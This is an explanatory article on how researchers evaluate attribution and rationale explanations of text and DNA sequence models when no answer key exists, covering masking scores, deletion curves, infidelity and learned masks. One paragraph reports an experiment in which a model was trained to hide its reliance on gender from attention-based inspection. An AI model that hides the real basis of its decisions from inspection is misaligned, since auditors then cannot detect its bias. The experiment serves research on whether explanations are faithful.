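# Evaluating explanations of sequence models without ground-truth importance labels

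## What an explanation of a sequence prediction is, and why no answer key exists

A sequence model is a machine-learning model that takes an ordered string of symbols, such as the words of a film review, the nucleotides of a stretch of DNA or the amino acids of a protein, and computes a prediction from it. It might predict that the review is favourable, or that a certain protein will bind to the DNA. Most such models today are neural networks with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell by looking at those numbers why the model classified a particular review as favourable. Researchers have therefore built explanation methods, which mark the parts of the input that mattered to the prediction.

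The marking usually takes one of two forms. An attribution scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to one prediction. A rationale is a subset of the input offered as the basis of the prediction. Dozens of methods exist, and they often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Anyone relying on one of these explanations needs a way to evaluate it. For ordinary trained models, there is no list of the parts of the input the model really used, so the obvious check, comparing the explanation with such a list, is impossible.

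### Tokens

Before a model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, the units the model works with. Using whole words as tokens requires a very large vocabulary, and the model cannot represent a word outside it. Single characters avoid that problem, but they make sequences longer, which require more computation to process, as *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) explains. Most text models now use word pieces. A common way to choose the pieces is byte pair encoding (BPE), a compression algorithm that *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) adapted to language. It starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols into a new symbol until the vocabulary is large enough. A frequent word ends up as one token, while a rare one such as "unwatchable" may be split into "un", "watch"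 and "able". Vocabularies have grown from about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2 to 262,000 in Gemma 3, according to *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026).

DNA has four letters and no spaces. *The DNA dialect* (Veiner and Supek, 2026) points out that it has no well-defined words and that its regulatory features often overlap. So the designers of each model have to choose a unit for dividing the sequence. The table uses the string TGATAAGCTTGC as an example. Its first six letters match a motif (a short recurring pattern in DNA or RNA) that proteins of the GATA family bind to. The table shows the main ways to divide the string, with examples of models that use each, according to *Transformer models in genomics* (Farooq, Atito and colleagues, 2026) and *DNATokenizer* (Niktab and Patel, 2026).

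| Scheme | Tokens for TGATAAGCTTGC | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Single nucleotides | T, G, A, T, A, A, G, C, T, T, G, C | HyenaDNA, Evo 2 |
| Overlapping 6-letter blocks | TGATAA, GATAAG, ATAAGC and four more | DNABERT |
| Non-overlapping 6-letter blocks | TGATAA, GCTTGC | Nucleotide Transformer |
| BPE | depends on the vocabulary; perhaps TGATAA, GC, TTGC | DNABERT-2, GENA-LM |

The choice of tokens limits what an explanation can show. With single nucleotides, every letter can have its own score. With non-overlapping blocks, six letters share one score, so we can't tell which of them mattered. These blocks are also sensitive to small shifts. Adding one A to the front of the string changes the tokens to ATGATA, AGCTTG and a leftover C, so the motif now straddles a boundary. With overlapping blocks, neighbouring tokens share five of their six letters, so hiding one token leaves most of its content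 visible in its neighbours. Niktab and Patel describe this leak as a problem in training, where the model can work out a hidden token from its neighbours. It is just as much a problem when testing an explanation by hiding tokens.

No tokenization scheme has proved best for DNA models, so explanations of different models come in different units. In the matched comparisons of *GENEB* (2026), a benchmark of genomic models, single nucleotides beat BPE in one setting and BPE beat fixed-length blocks in another, each time by less than 0.04 on a correlation measure whose maximum is 1. A token that looks like a motif may not be one, as Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) caution about fixed-length blocks in *Deep Learning for Deciphering the Plant Cis-Regulatory Code*.

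### From a prediction to an explanation

The network operates on numbers, so each token first becomes a vector. Many DNA models use one-hot encoding, which represents each nucleotide as a vector of one 1 and three 0s. Language models learn a longer vector for each token in the vocabulary.

At the other end, a classifier returns one score per class. For a review, the scores might be 2.1 for "favourable" and −0.7 for "unfavourable", which a standard formula called the softmax converts into probabilities of 94% and 6%. An explanation method usually works on one of these numbers, most often the score of the predicted class, written f(x) for an input x. Some DNA models instead return a profile of activity along the sequence, which researchers have to reduce to one number before they can use most methods. Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026) warn in *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in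 Regulatory Genomics* that this reduction can strongly affect the attribution.

The method that needs the least computation is the gradient, the rate at which f(x) changes when one input number changes slightly. It can miss an important feature when the score has levelled off, because a small change to the input then has no effect on the score, even though removing the feature would change it a great deal. For DNA, as Nagai and colleagues mention, the gradient describes inputs that are slightly more A and slightly less C, which don't correspond to any real molecule.

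Integrated gradients avoid the levelling-off problem by starting from a baseline x′, a neutral input such as all zeros, and adding up gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the real input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The resulting scores sum exactly to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the prediction and the baseline prediction.

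DeepLIFT also uses a baseline. It compares each neuron's activation on the real input with its activation on the baseline, and passes the differences back through the network to the input. The contributions again sum to f(x) − f(x′). Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, roughly in proportion to what each fed forward. It repeats this layer by layer, keeping the total constant.

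LIME explains a prediction without using the model's internals. It creates many altered copies of the input, typically with some words missing, and records the model's output on each. It then fits a simple linear model to these results and uses the coefficients as word scores. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes LIME's use on a fake news detector built on the language model BERT, and notes that the scores need not add up to the model's output.

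SHAP borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Imagine adding the tokens one at a time in random order: a token's Shapley value is the average change in the output at the moment it joins. For d tokens and a function v(S) that gives the output when only the tokens in S are present,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

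where N is the set of all the tokens. An exact calculation needs 2^d values of v, already more than a million for a sentence of 20 tokens, so practical versions sample. They also need a decision about what the model should receive in place of an absent token.

In silico mutagenesis, common in genomics, replaces each nucleotide in turn with each of the three alternatives and records how the prediction changes. A sequence of 1,000 letters requires 3,000 altered copies. The procedure is easy to understand, but changing one letter at a time can miss a feature that occurs twice in the sequence, because the other copy may keep the prediction high.

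Any transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, computes attention weights as part of making a prediction. Each token's new vector is a weighted average of vectors computed from the other tokens and from itself, with weights that sum to one. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024) observe in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, their survey of more than 110 methods, that it is doubtful whether a large weight means a large influence on the prediction, even though the weights look like a record of what the model attended to.

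Selected rationales are commonly produced with two networks. The first selects a subset of the tokens, and the second makes the prediction from that subset alone. The second network therefore cannot have used tokens outside the subset, but this does not explain why the first network selected the tokens it did.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, as an example from Sarpong and Commey shows. The model is f = x₁x₂, where x₁ can be read as the presence of "not" and x₂ as the presence of "bad", so the score is 1 only when the review contains both. Integrated gradients assign each word 1/2 from a baseline with neither word, but assign 1 to "bad" and 0 to "not" from a baseline that already contains "not". The plain gradient assigns each word 1. All three calculations are correct, and the function is fully known. The results differ because each calculation measures something different.

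### Faithfulness, plausibility and readability

"Good explanation" can mean several things, and much of the confusion in this field comes from conflating them. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues for keeping them apart. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, which in practice means how well it matches human judgment or biological knowledge of what is relevant. Readability, which the paper lists separately, is how easily a person can understand the explanation and use it correctly. Not everyone draws these lines in the same place, and Lyu and colleagues, for instance, count being understandable as part of plausibility.

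An explanation can have one of these qualities without the others. In an example from Lyu and colleagues, a classifier of film reviews relies on "the" and "a" because of some accident in its training data. An explanation that highlights those words is faithful but looks absurd, while one that highlights "awesome" and "great" looks sensible but is false. Someone who sees only the absurd explanation cannot tell whether the model is odd or the explanation is wrong. A printout of every number in the network would also be perfectly faithful, but it would be too hard to read to be useful.

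ATAC-seq is a laboratory method that finds accessible stretches of DNA with an enzyme, Tn5, which inserts itself more readily at some sequences than at others. Nagai and colleagues list this preference among the known distortions of such measurements. A hypothetical model might learn to predict the ATAC-seq signal partly from the sequences where Tn5 inserts most readily. An attribution that gave those sequences high scores would be faithful, but a biologist looking for binding sites might well dismiss it as noise. The same biologist would probably be pleased with an attribution that gave high scores to a nearby GATA motif, even though the model ignored that motif. The faithful attribution can also be more or less readable, depending on how it is displayed. A column of 2,000 decimals may carry the same information as a sequence logo, which draws each letter at a height proportional to its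 score, but patterns are much easier to see in the logo.

The main danger is an explanation with high plausibility and low faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false account of how the model reached it. Pruthi and colleagues, in an experiment described by Lyu and colleagues, deliberately produced a misleading explanation by training a model to place very little attention on words such as "he" and "she" while still using gender to make its predictions. Anyone who checked the attention weights would have found no sign of bias.

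An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon trust the model more when the highlights looked better, and so make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked.

### Why importance labels do not exist

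Evaluating the predictions themselves is routine. Researchers set aside reviews whose star ratings they know, or DNA sequences whose protein binding a laboratory has measured, and count how often the model is right. The labels don't depend on the model, so researchers can use the same set to test any model.

Importance labels would have to be specific to each model, because two classifiers with identical accuracy may rely on different words in the same review. Retraining a classifier may also change which words it relies on, so the retrained version would need new labels.

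No person could write the list either. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can supply correct answers from which an explanation method could learn. A computer can log every multiplication the network performs, but the log contains millions of intermediate numbers, none of them labelled as importance. The "not bad" example suggests that even someone who understood the function perfectly would still have to choose what importance means. The answer key is therefore missing partly because large networks are poorly understood and partly because there is no agreed definition of importance.

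Human highlights, where annotators mark the words that justify a verdict on a review, can't replace the missing labels because they record what people would use rather than what the model used. Lyu and colleagues give the extreme case of asking people which words mattered to their own judgement, then presenting the answer as an explanation of the model. It would match human reasoning completely but contain no information about the model. The mismatch does most harm where the model is wrong, because a faithful explanation should show what misled the model, and highlights that justify the right answer will often mark something else.

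Genomics has motif annotations, which record the sites where proteins bind, or are likely to bind, in a cell. A model can predict well without using a given site by relying on another sequence that tends to occur near it. Attribution scores, as Zhao and colleagues put it, represent the sensitivity of the model; they do not show that a protein binds there or that the site does anything in a living plant. A mismatch between attribution and annotation therefore does not by itself show that the explanation is wrong.

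### What researchers use instead

Researchers use five kinds of evidence in place of the missing labels. They mask either the tokens that an explanation marks as important or all the others, and measure how the model's output changes. The standard comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores are based on this idea. They also plant a signal in artificial data that a model must use to succeed, and check whether the explanation identifies it. They compare explanations with outside evidence, such as known motifs, laboratory measurements and human highlights. They give explanations to human readers and test what the readers can do with them. Finally, they test for consistency by checking whether explanations change when, and only when, something relevant has changed.

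Researchers who favour one kind of evidence tend to distrust another, and three disputes recur in the literature. One is about whether masking words measures their importance. Defenders value masking because it tests the trained model directly and doesn't rely on anyone's opinion about which words should matter. Critics reply that a review with half its words missing is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may fall because the input is strange, regardless of what the missing words contributed.

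Researchers also disagree about how often, in practice, explanations pass a test by giving away the answer, and about what would rule this out. Many tests check whether a second network, or a person, can recover the model's prediction from the explanation alone. An explanation method that showed a comma for every favourable review and a full stop for every unfavourable one would pass perfectly. Lyu and colleagues warn that a network can pick up cues like these that people would never notice.

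The last dispute is whether the tests agree with one another. According to Lyu and colleagues, researchers typically use a single test of faithfulness, and different tests often give inconsistent results. A method's rating can therefore depend on which test its evaluators chose, and there is no answer key to show which test is correct either.

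## Masking the input and asking the same model again

Masking is the most common test of an explanation, and it needs only the model that made the prediction. If hiding the tokens that the explanation marks as important greatly lowers the model's output, the model probably relied on them.

Which tokens a model uses is a fact about that model, so the evidence has to come from the model's own behaviour. Masking provides such evidence by changing one part of the input, holding everything else fixed and recording the effect. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed two masking tests for image classifiers and left human judges out of them, on the grounds that a person cannot tell whether an explanation gives the true cause of a decision. Masking works on any model that a researcher can run, and on wrong predictions as well as right ones. Hiding "the" and "a" would lower the output of the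 film-review classifier that relies on them, which would support an explanation that highlights those words even though an annotator would reject it.

Substitutes for the model's own behaviour can be badly misleading. Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026), in *DMDINTEL*, had GPT-4.1 rank the words of each text by their importance to its label, then used these rankings as ground truth for explanations of Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. Two annotators ranked 100 texts from each dataset, and their rankings mostly agreed with GPT-4.1's. This agreement makes the rankings plausible, but GPT-4.1 would have produced the same ones whichever words the other models had relied on.

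### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The two standard scores come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets. Let f(x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class, and let R be the set of tokens that the explanation marks. Write x∖R for the input without those tokens and x_R for the input with only those tokens. Then

$$\mathrm{comp}(R) = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus R}), \qquad \mathrm{suff}(R) = f(x) - f(x_R)$$

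Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's output when the tokens marked by the explanation are removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when only those tokens are kept, so lower is better, despite the name. Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.94 probability of being favourable. Without the words "superb" and "moving" the probability is 0.55, and with only those two words it is 0.90. An explanation that marks those two words has a comprehensiveness of 0.39 and a sufficiency of 0.04, both good scores.

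Either score can be negative. Comprehensiveness is negative when removing the supposedly important tokens makes the model more confident, which counts against the explanation. Sufficiency is negative when the model is more confident with only those tokens than with the full input, which counts in the explanation's favour.

Neither formula penalises length. An explanation that marks the whole review has a perfect sufficiency of zero, and its comprehensiveness is the full difference between the review and an empty page. Comparisons therefore have to fix the number of marked tokens. For attributions, which score every token, DeYoung and colleagues first took the top-scoring tokens up to the average length of a human rationale in the same dataset. But any single cutoff is arbitrary. A method that ranks the decisive word second gets no credit if the cutoff is one word and full credit if it is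 two. So they also averaged over several sizes, namely the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens:

$$\frac{1}{|B|+1}\sum_{k=0}^{|B|}\big[f(x) - f(x_{\setminus R_k})\big]$$

Here B is the set of sizes, R_k contains the tokens up to the k-th size, and R₀ is empty. The same averaging applies to sufficiency. Percentages make the sizes comparable across datasets whose average text length ranges from 16 to 4,761 tokens.

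### Why every score needs a random baseline

Hiding any half of the words in a review will usually change the model's output. Some of the hidden words will have mattered by chance, and the model may also react to how unnatural the remaining text is. A score therefore means little without a random baseline. DeYoung and colleagues computed one by giving tokens random importance scores and averaging the results over 10 runs. The table shows some of their results for BERT-based classifiers.

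| Dataset | Source of the ranking | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| | Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| | Random | 0.058 | 0.330 |
| FEVER (checking claims against sources) | LIME | 0.212 | 0.014 |
| | Attention | 0.037 | 0.122 |
| | Random | 0.034 | 0.122 |
| e-SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | LIME | 0.437 | 0.389 |
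| | Attention | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| | Random | 0.081 | 0.487 |

Scores from different datasets or models are not comparable without the scores for random tokens as a reference. On FEVER, attention has a sufficiency of 0.122, the same as random tokens. LIME's sufficiency of 0.389 on e-SNLI is a worse score, but it is about 0.10 better than random. Attention on e-SNLI is worse than random on sufficiency and slightly better on comprehensiveness.

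The random choice must hide as many tokens as the explanation does, since hiding more tokens generally does more damage. If the explanation is made of segments, the random choice should arguably also be made of segments of the same length. Ten scattered nucleotides can damage ten different motifs, so they are a poor comparison for a segment of ten adjacent nucleotides, which may fall between motifs and damage none.

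### Deletion and insertion curves

Instead of choosing a few sizes, one can remove tokens one after another, most important first, and plot the output at every step. This gives the deletion curve. The insertion curve starts from a fully masked input and restores tokens in the same order. If S_t is the top-ranked fraction t of the tokens, the areas under the two curves are

$$\mathrm{Del} = \int_0^1 f(x_{\setminus S_t})\,dt, \qquad \mathrm{Ins} = \int_0^1 f(x_{S_t})\,dt$$

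A good ranking makes the output collapse early in deletion and recover early in insertion, so a small deletion area and a large insertion area are better. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced both areas for images, where the units are pixels. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) interprets a deletion area of 0.27 for a picture of an albatross as meaning that about 27% of the pixels must be removed before the classifier no longer recognizes the bird at all. Strictly, that holds only for a curve that stays at 1 and then drops straight to 0, because a curve that declines gradually can have the same area.

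Deletion area and averaged comprehensiveness carry nearly the same information. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) points out that averaged comprehensiveness equals f(x) minus the deletion area if both use the same steps and weights.

### Infidelity

The scores so far use only the order of the tokens, or which tokens are in the marked set. Infidelity, from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, also tests the sizes of the attribution scores. It treats an attribution φ as a forecast. For a change I to the input, the forecast fall in the output is the sum of the attributions, each multiplied by how much its part of the input changes. Infidelity is the average squared error of this forecast:

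$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I^{\top}\phi - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

A lower score is better. The evaluator chooses the distribution of changes to average over, and this choice matters a great deal. In the earlier "not bad" model, f = x₁x₂, the gradient assigns (1, 1) to the two words, and integrated gradients assign (1/2, 1/2) or (0, 1), depending on the baseline.

If the evaluator removes one word at a time, each removal lowers the output by 1. The attribution (1, 1) then has an infidelity of 0, (1/2, 1/2) has 0.25 and (0, 1) has 0.5. If the evaluator always removes both words together, the output still falls by 1, so an attribution has an infidelity of 0 only if its two values sum to 1. Both versions of integrated gradients, (1/2, 1/2) and (0, 1), meet this condition, while (1, 1) sums to 2 and has an infidelity of 1.

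Yeh and colleagues prove this in general. The gradient minimises infidelity for tiny changes to single features. When features are removed one at a time, the scores that minimise it are the drops in the model's output after each removal. Shapley values minimise it under a particular weighting of random subsets. Infidelity therefore can't be used to choose between these methods until someone has decided which changes to the input are of interest. Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity can also rank two explanations in the opposite order from comprehensiveness or sufficiency.

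### Two copies of a motif

A constructed example shows what comprehensiveness and sufficiency each detect. A DNA sequence contains two copies, A and B, of the same motif. One model outputs 0.95 if at least one copy is present and 0.05 otherwise. A second model outputs 0.95 only if both copies are present. Assume that masking a copy hides it completely and has no side effects. The random segments in the table have the same length as the explanation and miss both copies.

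| Model | Explanation | Output without it | Output with only it | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either copy is enough | A | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| | A and B | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0 |
| | Random segments | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Both copies needed | A | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| | A and B | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0 |
| | Random segments | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.90 |

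For the first model, comprehensiveness gives copy A a score of zero, the same as random background, because copy B keeps the output high. Sufficiency gives copy A a perfect score, the same as the explanation that names both copies. For the second model, comprehensiveness gives one copy and two copies the same high score, since losing either copy lowers the output. Only sufficiency scores them differently, because copy A does nothing by itself.

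The two scores are therefore more informative together than alone. Good sufficiency with poor comprehensiveness suggests that the input contains other evidence for the same prediction. If comprehensiveness is good but sufficiency is poor, that suggests an interaction with something the explanation left out.

Whether the deletion curve or the insertion curve separates two rankings also depends on the model. In a sequence of ten equal segments, with A in one and B in another, the first ranking puts A and B first, and the second puts A first and B last. For the model that needs either copy, the deletion areas are about 0.19 for the first ranking and 0.91 for the second, while both insertion areas are 0.91. For the model that needs both copies, both deletion areas are about 0.10, while the insertion areas are 0.82 for the first ranking and 0.10 for the second.

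The explanation that names only copy A is right about the first model if it means that copy A is enough for the prediction, but wrong if it means that the prediction depends on copy A. Shanklin and colleagues observe that a set of marked tokens can be read either way, so evaluators have to specify the meaning before they can test the claim.

### Sufficient input subsets

For the model that needs either copy, the most helpful explanation would list two separate reasons for the prediction, where a single marked set would lump them together. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *What made you do this?*, designed a procedure that does this. They define a sufficient input subset as a minimal set of tokens that keeps the output at or above a chosen threshold τ when everything else is masked. The threshold stands for the decision of interest, such as "the model is at least 90% sure that the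 protein binds". The search has three steps:

1. Start with every token visible. Try masking each one, and permanently mask the token whose loss leaves the output highest. Repeat until no token is visible, and record the order. This is backward selection.
2. Starting from the fully masked input, restore tokens in reverse order, beginning with the last one masked, until the output reaches τ. The restored tokens are the first subset.
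3. Mask that subset and repeat the first two steps on the remaining tokens. Stop when the remaining tokens together no longer reach τ.

Because each round excludes the tokens already found, the subsets never overlap. Suppose τ is 0.9 and a copy counts only if all its letters are visible. For the model that requires only one copy, backward selection masks the background and all of one copy before any of the other, because the output can stay high while one copy is intact. The intact copy becomes the first subset, and the next round finds the other. For the model that requires both copies, all their letters remain unmasked to the end, and the procedure returns them as one subset. Carter and colleagues show the same behaviour for a general class of "or" and "and" functions.

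Backward selection has to run to the end because the output can dip below the threshold and recover. In one image of a handwritten 9, stopping at the first dip would have produced a much larger subset than the full search found, although the classifier gave both a probability of about 0.70.

The procedure has two guarantees, stated as propositions. The first is that masking any one further token from a subset takes the output below τ, and that no smaller set reached the threshold during the backward selection that produced the subset. This is weaker than full minimality because the search examines only a tiny share of the possible sets and may miss a smaller one. The second is that masking all the subsets together takes the output below τ, unless they cover the entire input, so the tokens outside them cannot support the decision by themselves. If a fully masked input already reaches the threshold,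 the procedure returns nothing, because there is no particular evidence to find.

The search is slow. For a DNA sequence of 101 letters, the first backward pass alone evaluates 5,151 altered inputs, although a computer can process many of them at once. Avoiding this search is one reason to train a second network that produces a mask directly.

#### Beer reviews

Carter and colleagues trained a neural network on 70,000 beer reviews to predict the aroma rating on a scale from 0 to 1, and counted predictions of at least 0.85 as strongly positive. The median sufficient subset contained 3.9% of the words in a review. For comparison, they added words in the order other methods ranked them until the prediction reached the same threshold. Integrated gradients needed a median of 7.7% of the words, LIME 7.2%, and ranking words by the effect of masking each one separately 5.1%. When the other methods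 could use only as many words as the sufficient subsets contained, their selections often gave predictions far below the threshold. The comparison favours sufficient subsets because the search for them optimises almost exactly what the comparison measures.

Carter and colleagues also used reviews in which people had marked the sentences about aroma. They gave the network only those sentences and subtracted its original output from the new one. This is sufficiency with the sign reversed, so a value near zero means that the marked sentences were enough to reproduce the original output. The values varied widely. For one review, the output fell by about 0.30 from 0.928, so the network must have relied partly on something else.

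They then compared this quality score with the overlap between the sufficient subsets and the human-chosen sentences, and found a Pearson correlation of 0.491. The subsets tended to lie inside the human-chosen sentences when those sentences were enough for the model, and elsewhere when they were not. A faithful explanation should behave like this, agreeing with people only to the extent that the model does.

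The correlation of 0.491 is limited support because it accounts for only about a quarter of the variation, and some of it follows from how the two quantities are measured. Both come from masking the input to the same network, and if no set of words in the human sentences can reach the threshold, any sufficient subset must include words outside them.

The same data illustrate why importance labels must be specific to each model. Carter and colleagues trained a second network with a different architecture. On test reviews, the two networks' predictions correlated almost equally well with the true aroma ratings, at 0.756 and 0.741. Yet the subsets found for one network were typically not enough for the other to reach the same decision. The second network often relied on general praise such as "delicious" or "very nice", while the first more often used combinations such as "complex aroma".

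#### Transcription factor binding

Transcription factors are proteins that bind to DNA and help switch genes on or off. Carter and colleagues trained a separate network on each of 422 datasets. Each dataset records which 101-letter sequences one such protein binds. They set τ at the 90th percentile of each network's outputs, so the procedure explained only the top tenth of predictions. To mask a letter, they replaced its one-hot vector with 0.25 for each of the four nucleotides, the usual code for an unreadable letter. Most sequences yielded a single subset.

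They then aligned each subset with the protein's known motif in JASPAR, a public database that gives the probability of each nucleotide at each position in a motif. To measure the mismatch, they summed the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, across positions. Sufficient subsets matched the known motifs significantly better than every competing method's selections did (p ≤ 0.00001 in each comparison). Clusters of the subsets consisted of short sequences that resembled the known motif, even though the procedure does not require neighbouring letters to stay together.

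This is stronger evidence than the word counts for beer reviews, because the search had no access to JASPAR. Its weakness is that it assumes such accurate networks must have learned the real binding mechanism, and not another sequence that tends to occur nearby.

### Models that generate text

Large language models are often still used to choose among a few answers, and the original formulas then apply unchanged. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) used both scores to test how removing attention layers to make a model more efficient affects its explanations. They tested five language models on eight datasets, masking the top 10% to 50% of tokens as ranked by LIME or by Kernel SHAP, which approximates Shapley values. The scores often got worse after layers were removed, and they sometimes shifted considerably while accuracy stayed the same. Such shifts may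 reflect lower confidence, because a less confident model has less probability to lose when tokens are masked.

Free text has no fixed list of classes, and a model given a masked prompt will usually write something different. Researchers get around this by keeping the original response y fixed and computing how probable the model finds it after each change to the prompt x. The model scores each token of the old response in turn, given the prompt and the earlier response tokens. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole response. Long responses have tiny probabilities: 200 tokens at 0.9 each multiply to less than one in a billion. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which studies models that reason about images and text, therefore uses the geometric mean per token:

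$$f(x) = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big)$$

For the 200-token response, this gives 0.9. The paper computes the deletion and insertion curves as before, but rescales each one using its fully masked and unmasked values as endpoints. It also forces each curve to move in only one direction, so the score does not reflect any increase in the response's probability during deletion.

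Keeping the response fixed can understate the prompt's importance. Once a response has begun "The capital of France is", the model can predict "Paris" almost without the prompt. Masking the question may then have little effect on the later tokens, even if the question determined the opening words, and a long response can dilute the effect on the few tokens that mattered.

Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, used a score from Blücher and colleagues that compares a ranking with its reverse. They gave 350 questions, with passages containing the answers, to Llama 3.1-8B and removed input tokens in two orders, least important first and most important first. The score is the difference between the two results. When results were measured by similarity to the original output, random rankings scored −0.006, close to the expected zero. Attention rollout,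 which multiplies attention weights through the layers, scored 0.082, and a version of LRP adapted to transformers scored 0.323.

Masking a prompt also requires a decision about what to put in place of a missing token. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid choosing a single replacement. They compare the probability of the response given the full prompt with its probability when one prompt token is unknown:

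$$A_\mu = \log\frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x \text{ with token } \mu \text{ unknown})}$$

The denominator averages over every token in the vocabulary, weighting each by the probability the model assigns it in that position. A prompt token that is easy to guess from its neighbours will therefore tend to score near zero, even if the response depends on it.

Some newer tests mask tokens at random, using each token's attribution score to set its probability of being kept. This makes it harder to ensure that every method keeps the same amount of input. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that a method with higher average attribution scores keeps more of the input, which gives it an unfair advantage. The paper proposes comparing all methods at the same average probability of keeping a token.

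Many commercial models don't provide access to their probabilities. For these, *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) has the model write a new response from the masked input. A separate network then estimates whether the new response entails or contradicts the original. The paper calls this estimate sufficiency when only the marked sentences remain and comprehensiveness when they are removed, so high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness are good, the reverse of the usual convention. The main argument for masking is that the evidence comes from the tested model alone, and this method weakens that argument because the result also depends on how the second network compares the meanings of the two texts.

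## Learned masks that divide a sequence into shown and hidden segments

Most of the explanations tested so far pick out single tokens scattered anywhere in the input, which can make them hard to interpret even when they score well. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, gives the example of a model that checks a claim about the Rodney King riots against a passage of evidence. The most important tokens might be "Rodney", "California" and "USA", but a reader can't tell from these how the model connected the claim with the evidence. The phrases "the most populous county in the USA" and "Los Angeles County" come much closer to explaining the connection. The problem is worse in DNA, because a single nucleotide means almost nothing and the features biologists recognise, such as motifs, are continuous stretches of sequence.

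Researchers can divide a sequence into a shown part and a hidden part and run the same classifier on each. If the division is right, the classifier should do well on the shown part and badly on the hidden part. To avoid a slow search for every sequence, some researchers train a second network to produce the mask in one step.

### From photographs to DNA

Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022) developed the method for image classifiers in *What You See is What You Classify*. They keep the classifier frozen and train a second network, the Explainer, which takes an image and returns one mask for each class. A mask has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 turns it black. Nearly all the computation is in training, which took up to 12 hours on one dataset. The trained Explainer then masked 210 images in 8 seconds, while RISE took 75 minutes.

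Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026), in *What You Read is What You Classify*, adapted the method to DNA. A mask can dim a pixel to a quarter of its brightness, but it can't scale a token such as TGATAA directly, so they multiply the token's embedding, the vector that represents it inside the classifier, by the mask value. A value of 0.25 shrinks the vector to a quarter of its length without changing its direction, so in their account the token keeps its meaning but loses influence. This may not hold for every transformer, because many include layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector to a standard size and can undo much of the shrinking.

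Their classifier is a fine-tuned Nucleotide Transformer with 50 million parameters. It reads 1,500 nucleotides as 250 six-letter tokens and predicts which organism the DNA came from at three levels: superkingdom (archaea, bacteria, eukaryotes or viruses), phylum (55 options) and genus (1,878 options). It averages the transformer's output vectors over all tokens before classifying. A token with an embedding of zero still has an output vector, and at first a completely masked sequence did not give the evenly spread probabilities expected from a blank input. Berman and colleagues fixed this by applying the mask again, to the output vectors, just before the averaging.

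The Explainer is a small recurrent network that reads the sequence in both directions. Berman and colleagues trained it on 239,391 of the classifier's training sequences and tested it on 103,638 new ones.

### The four loss terms

During training, the Explainer minimises the sum of four terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{c} + \mathcal{L}_{e} + \mathcal{L}_{a} + \mathcal{L}_{tv}$$

The last three can have different weights, but Berman and colleagues set them all to 1. The mask for the correct class is m, and its complement, 1 − m, hides what m shows. Another mask, n, takes the highest value at each token across the masks for all the other classes.

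The classification term is the usual cross-entropy loss. It is low when the classifier, given the sequence masked by m, assigns a high probability to the correct class. The entropy term concerns the complement. If p̃ stands for the classifier's probabilities when it receives only what m hides, and C is the number of classes, then

$$\mathcal{L}_{e} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\tilde p_c \log \tilde p_c$$

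This is lowest when all the classes are equally probable, meaning that the hidden part contains no usable evidence.

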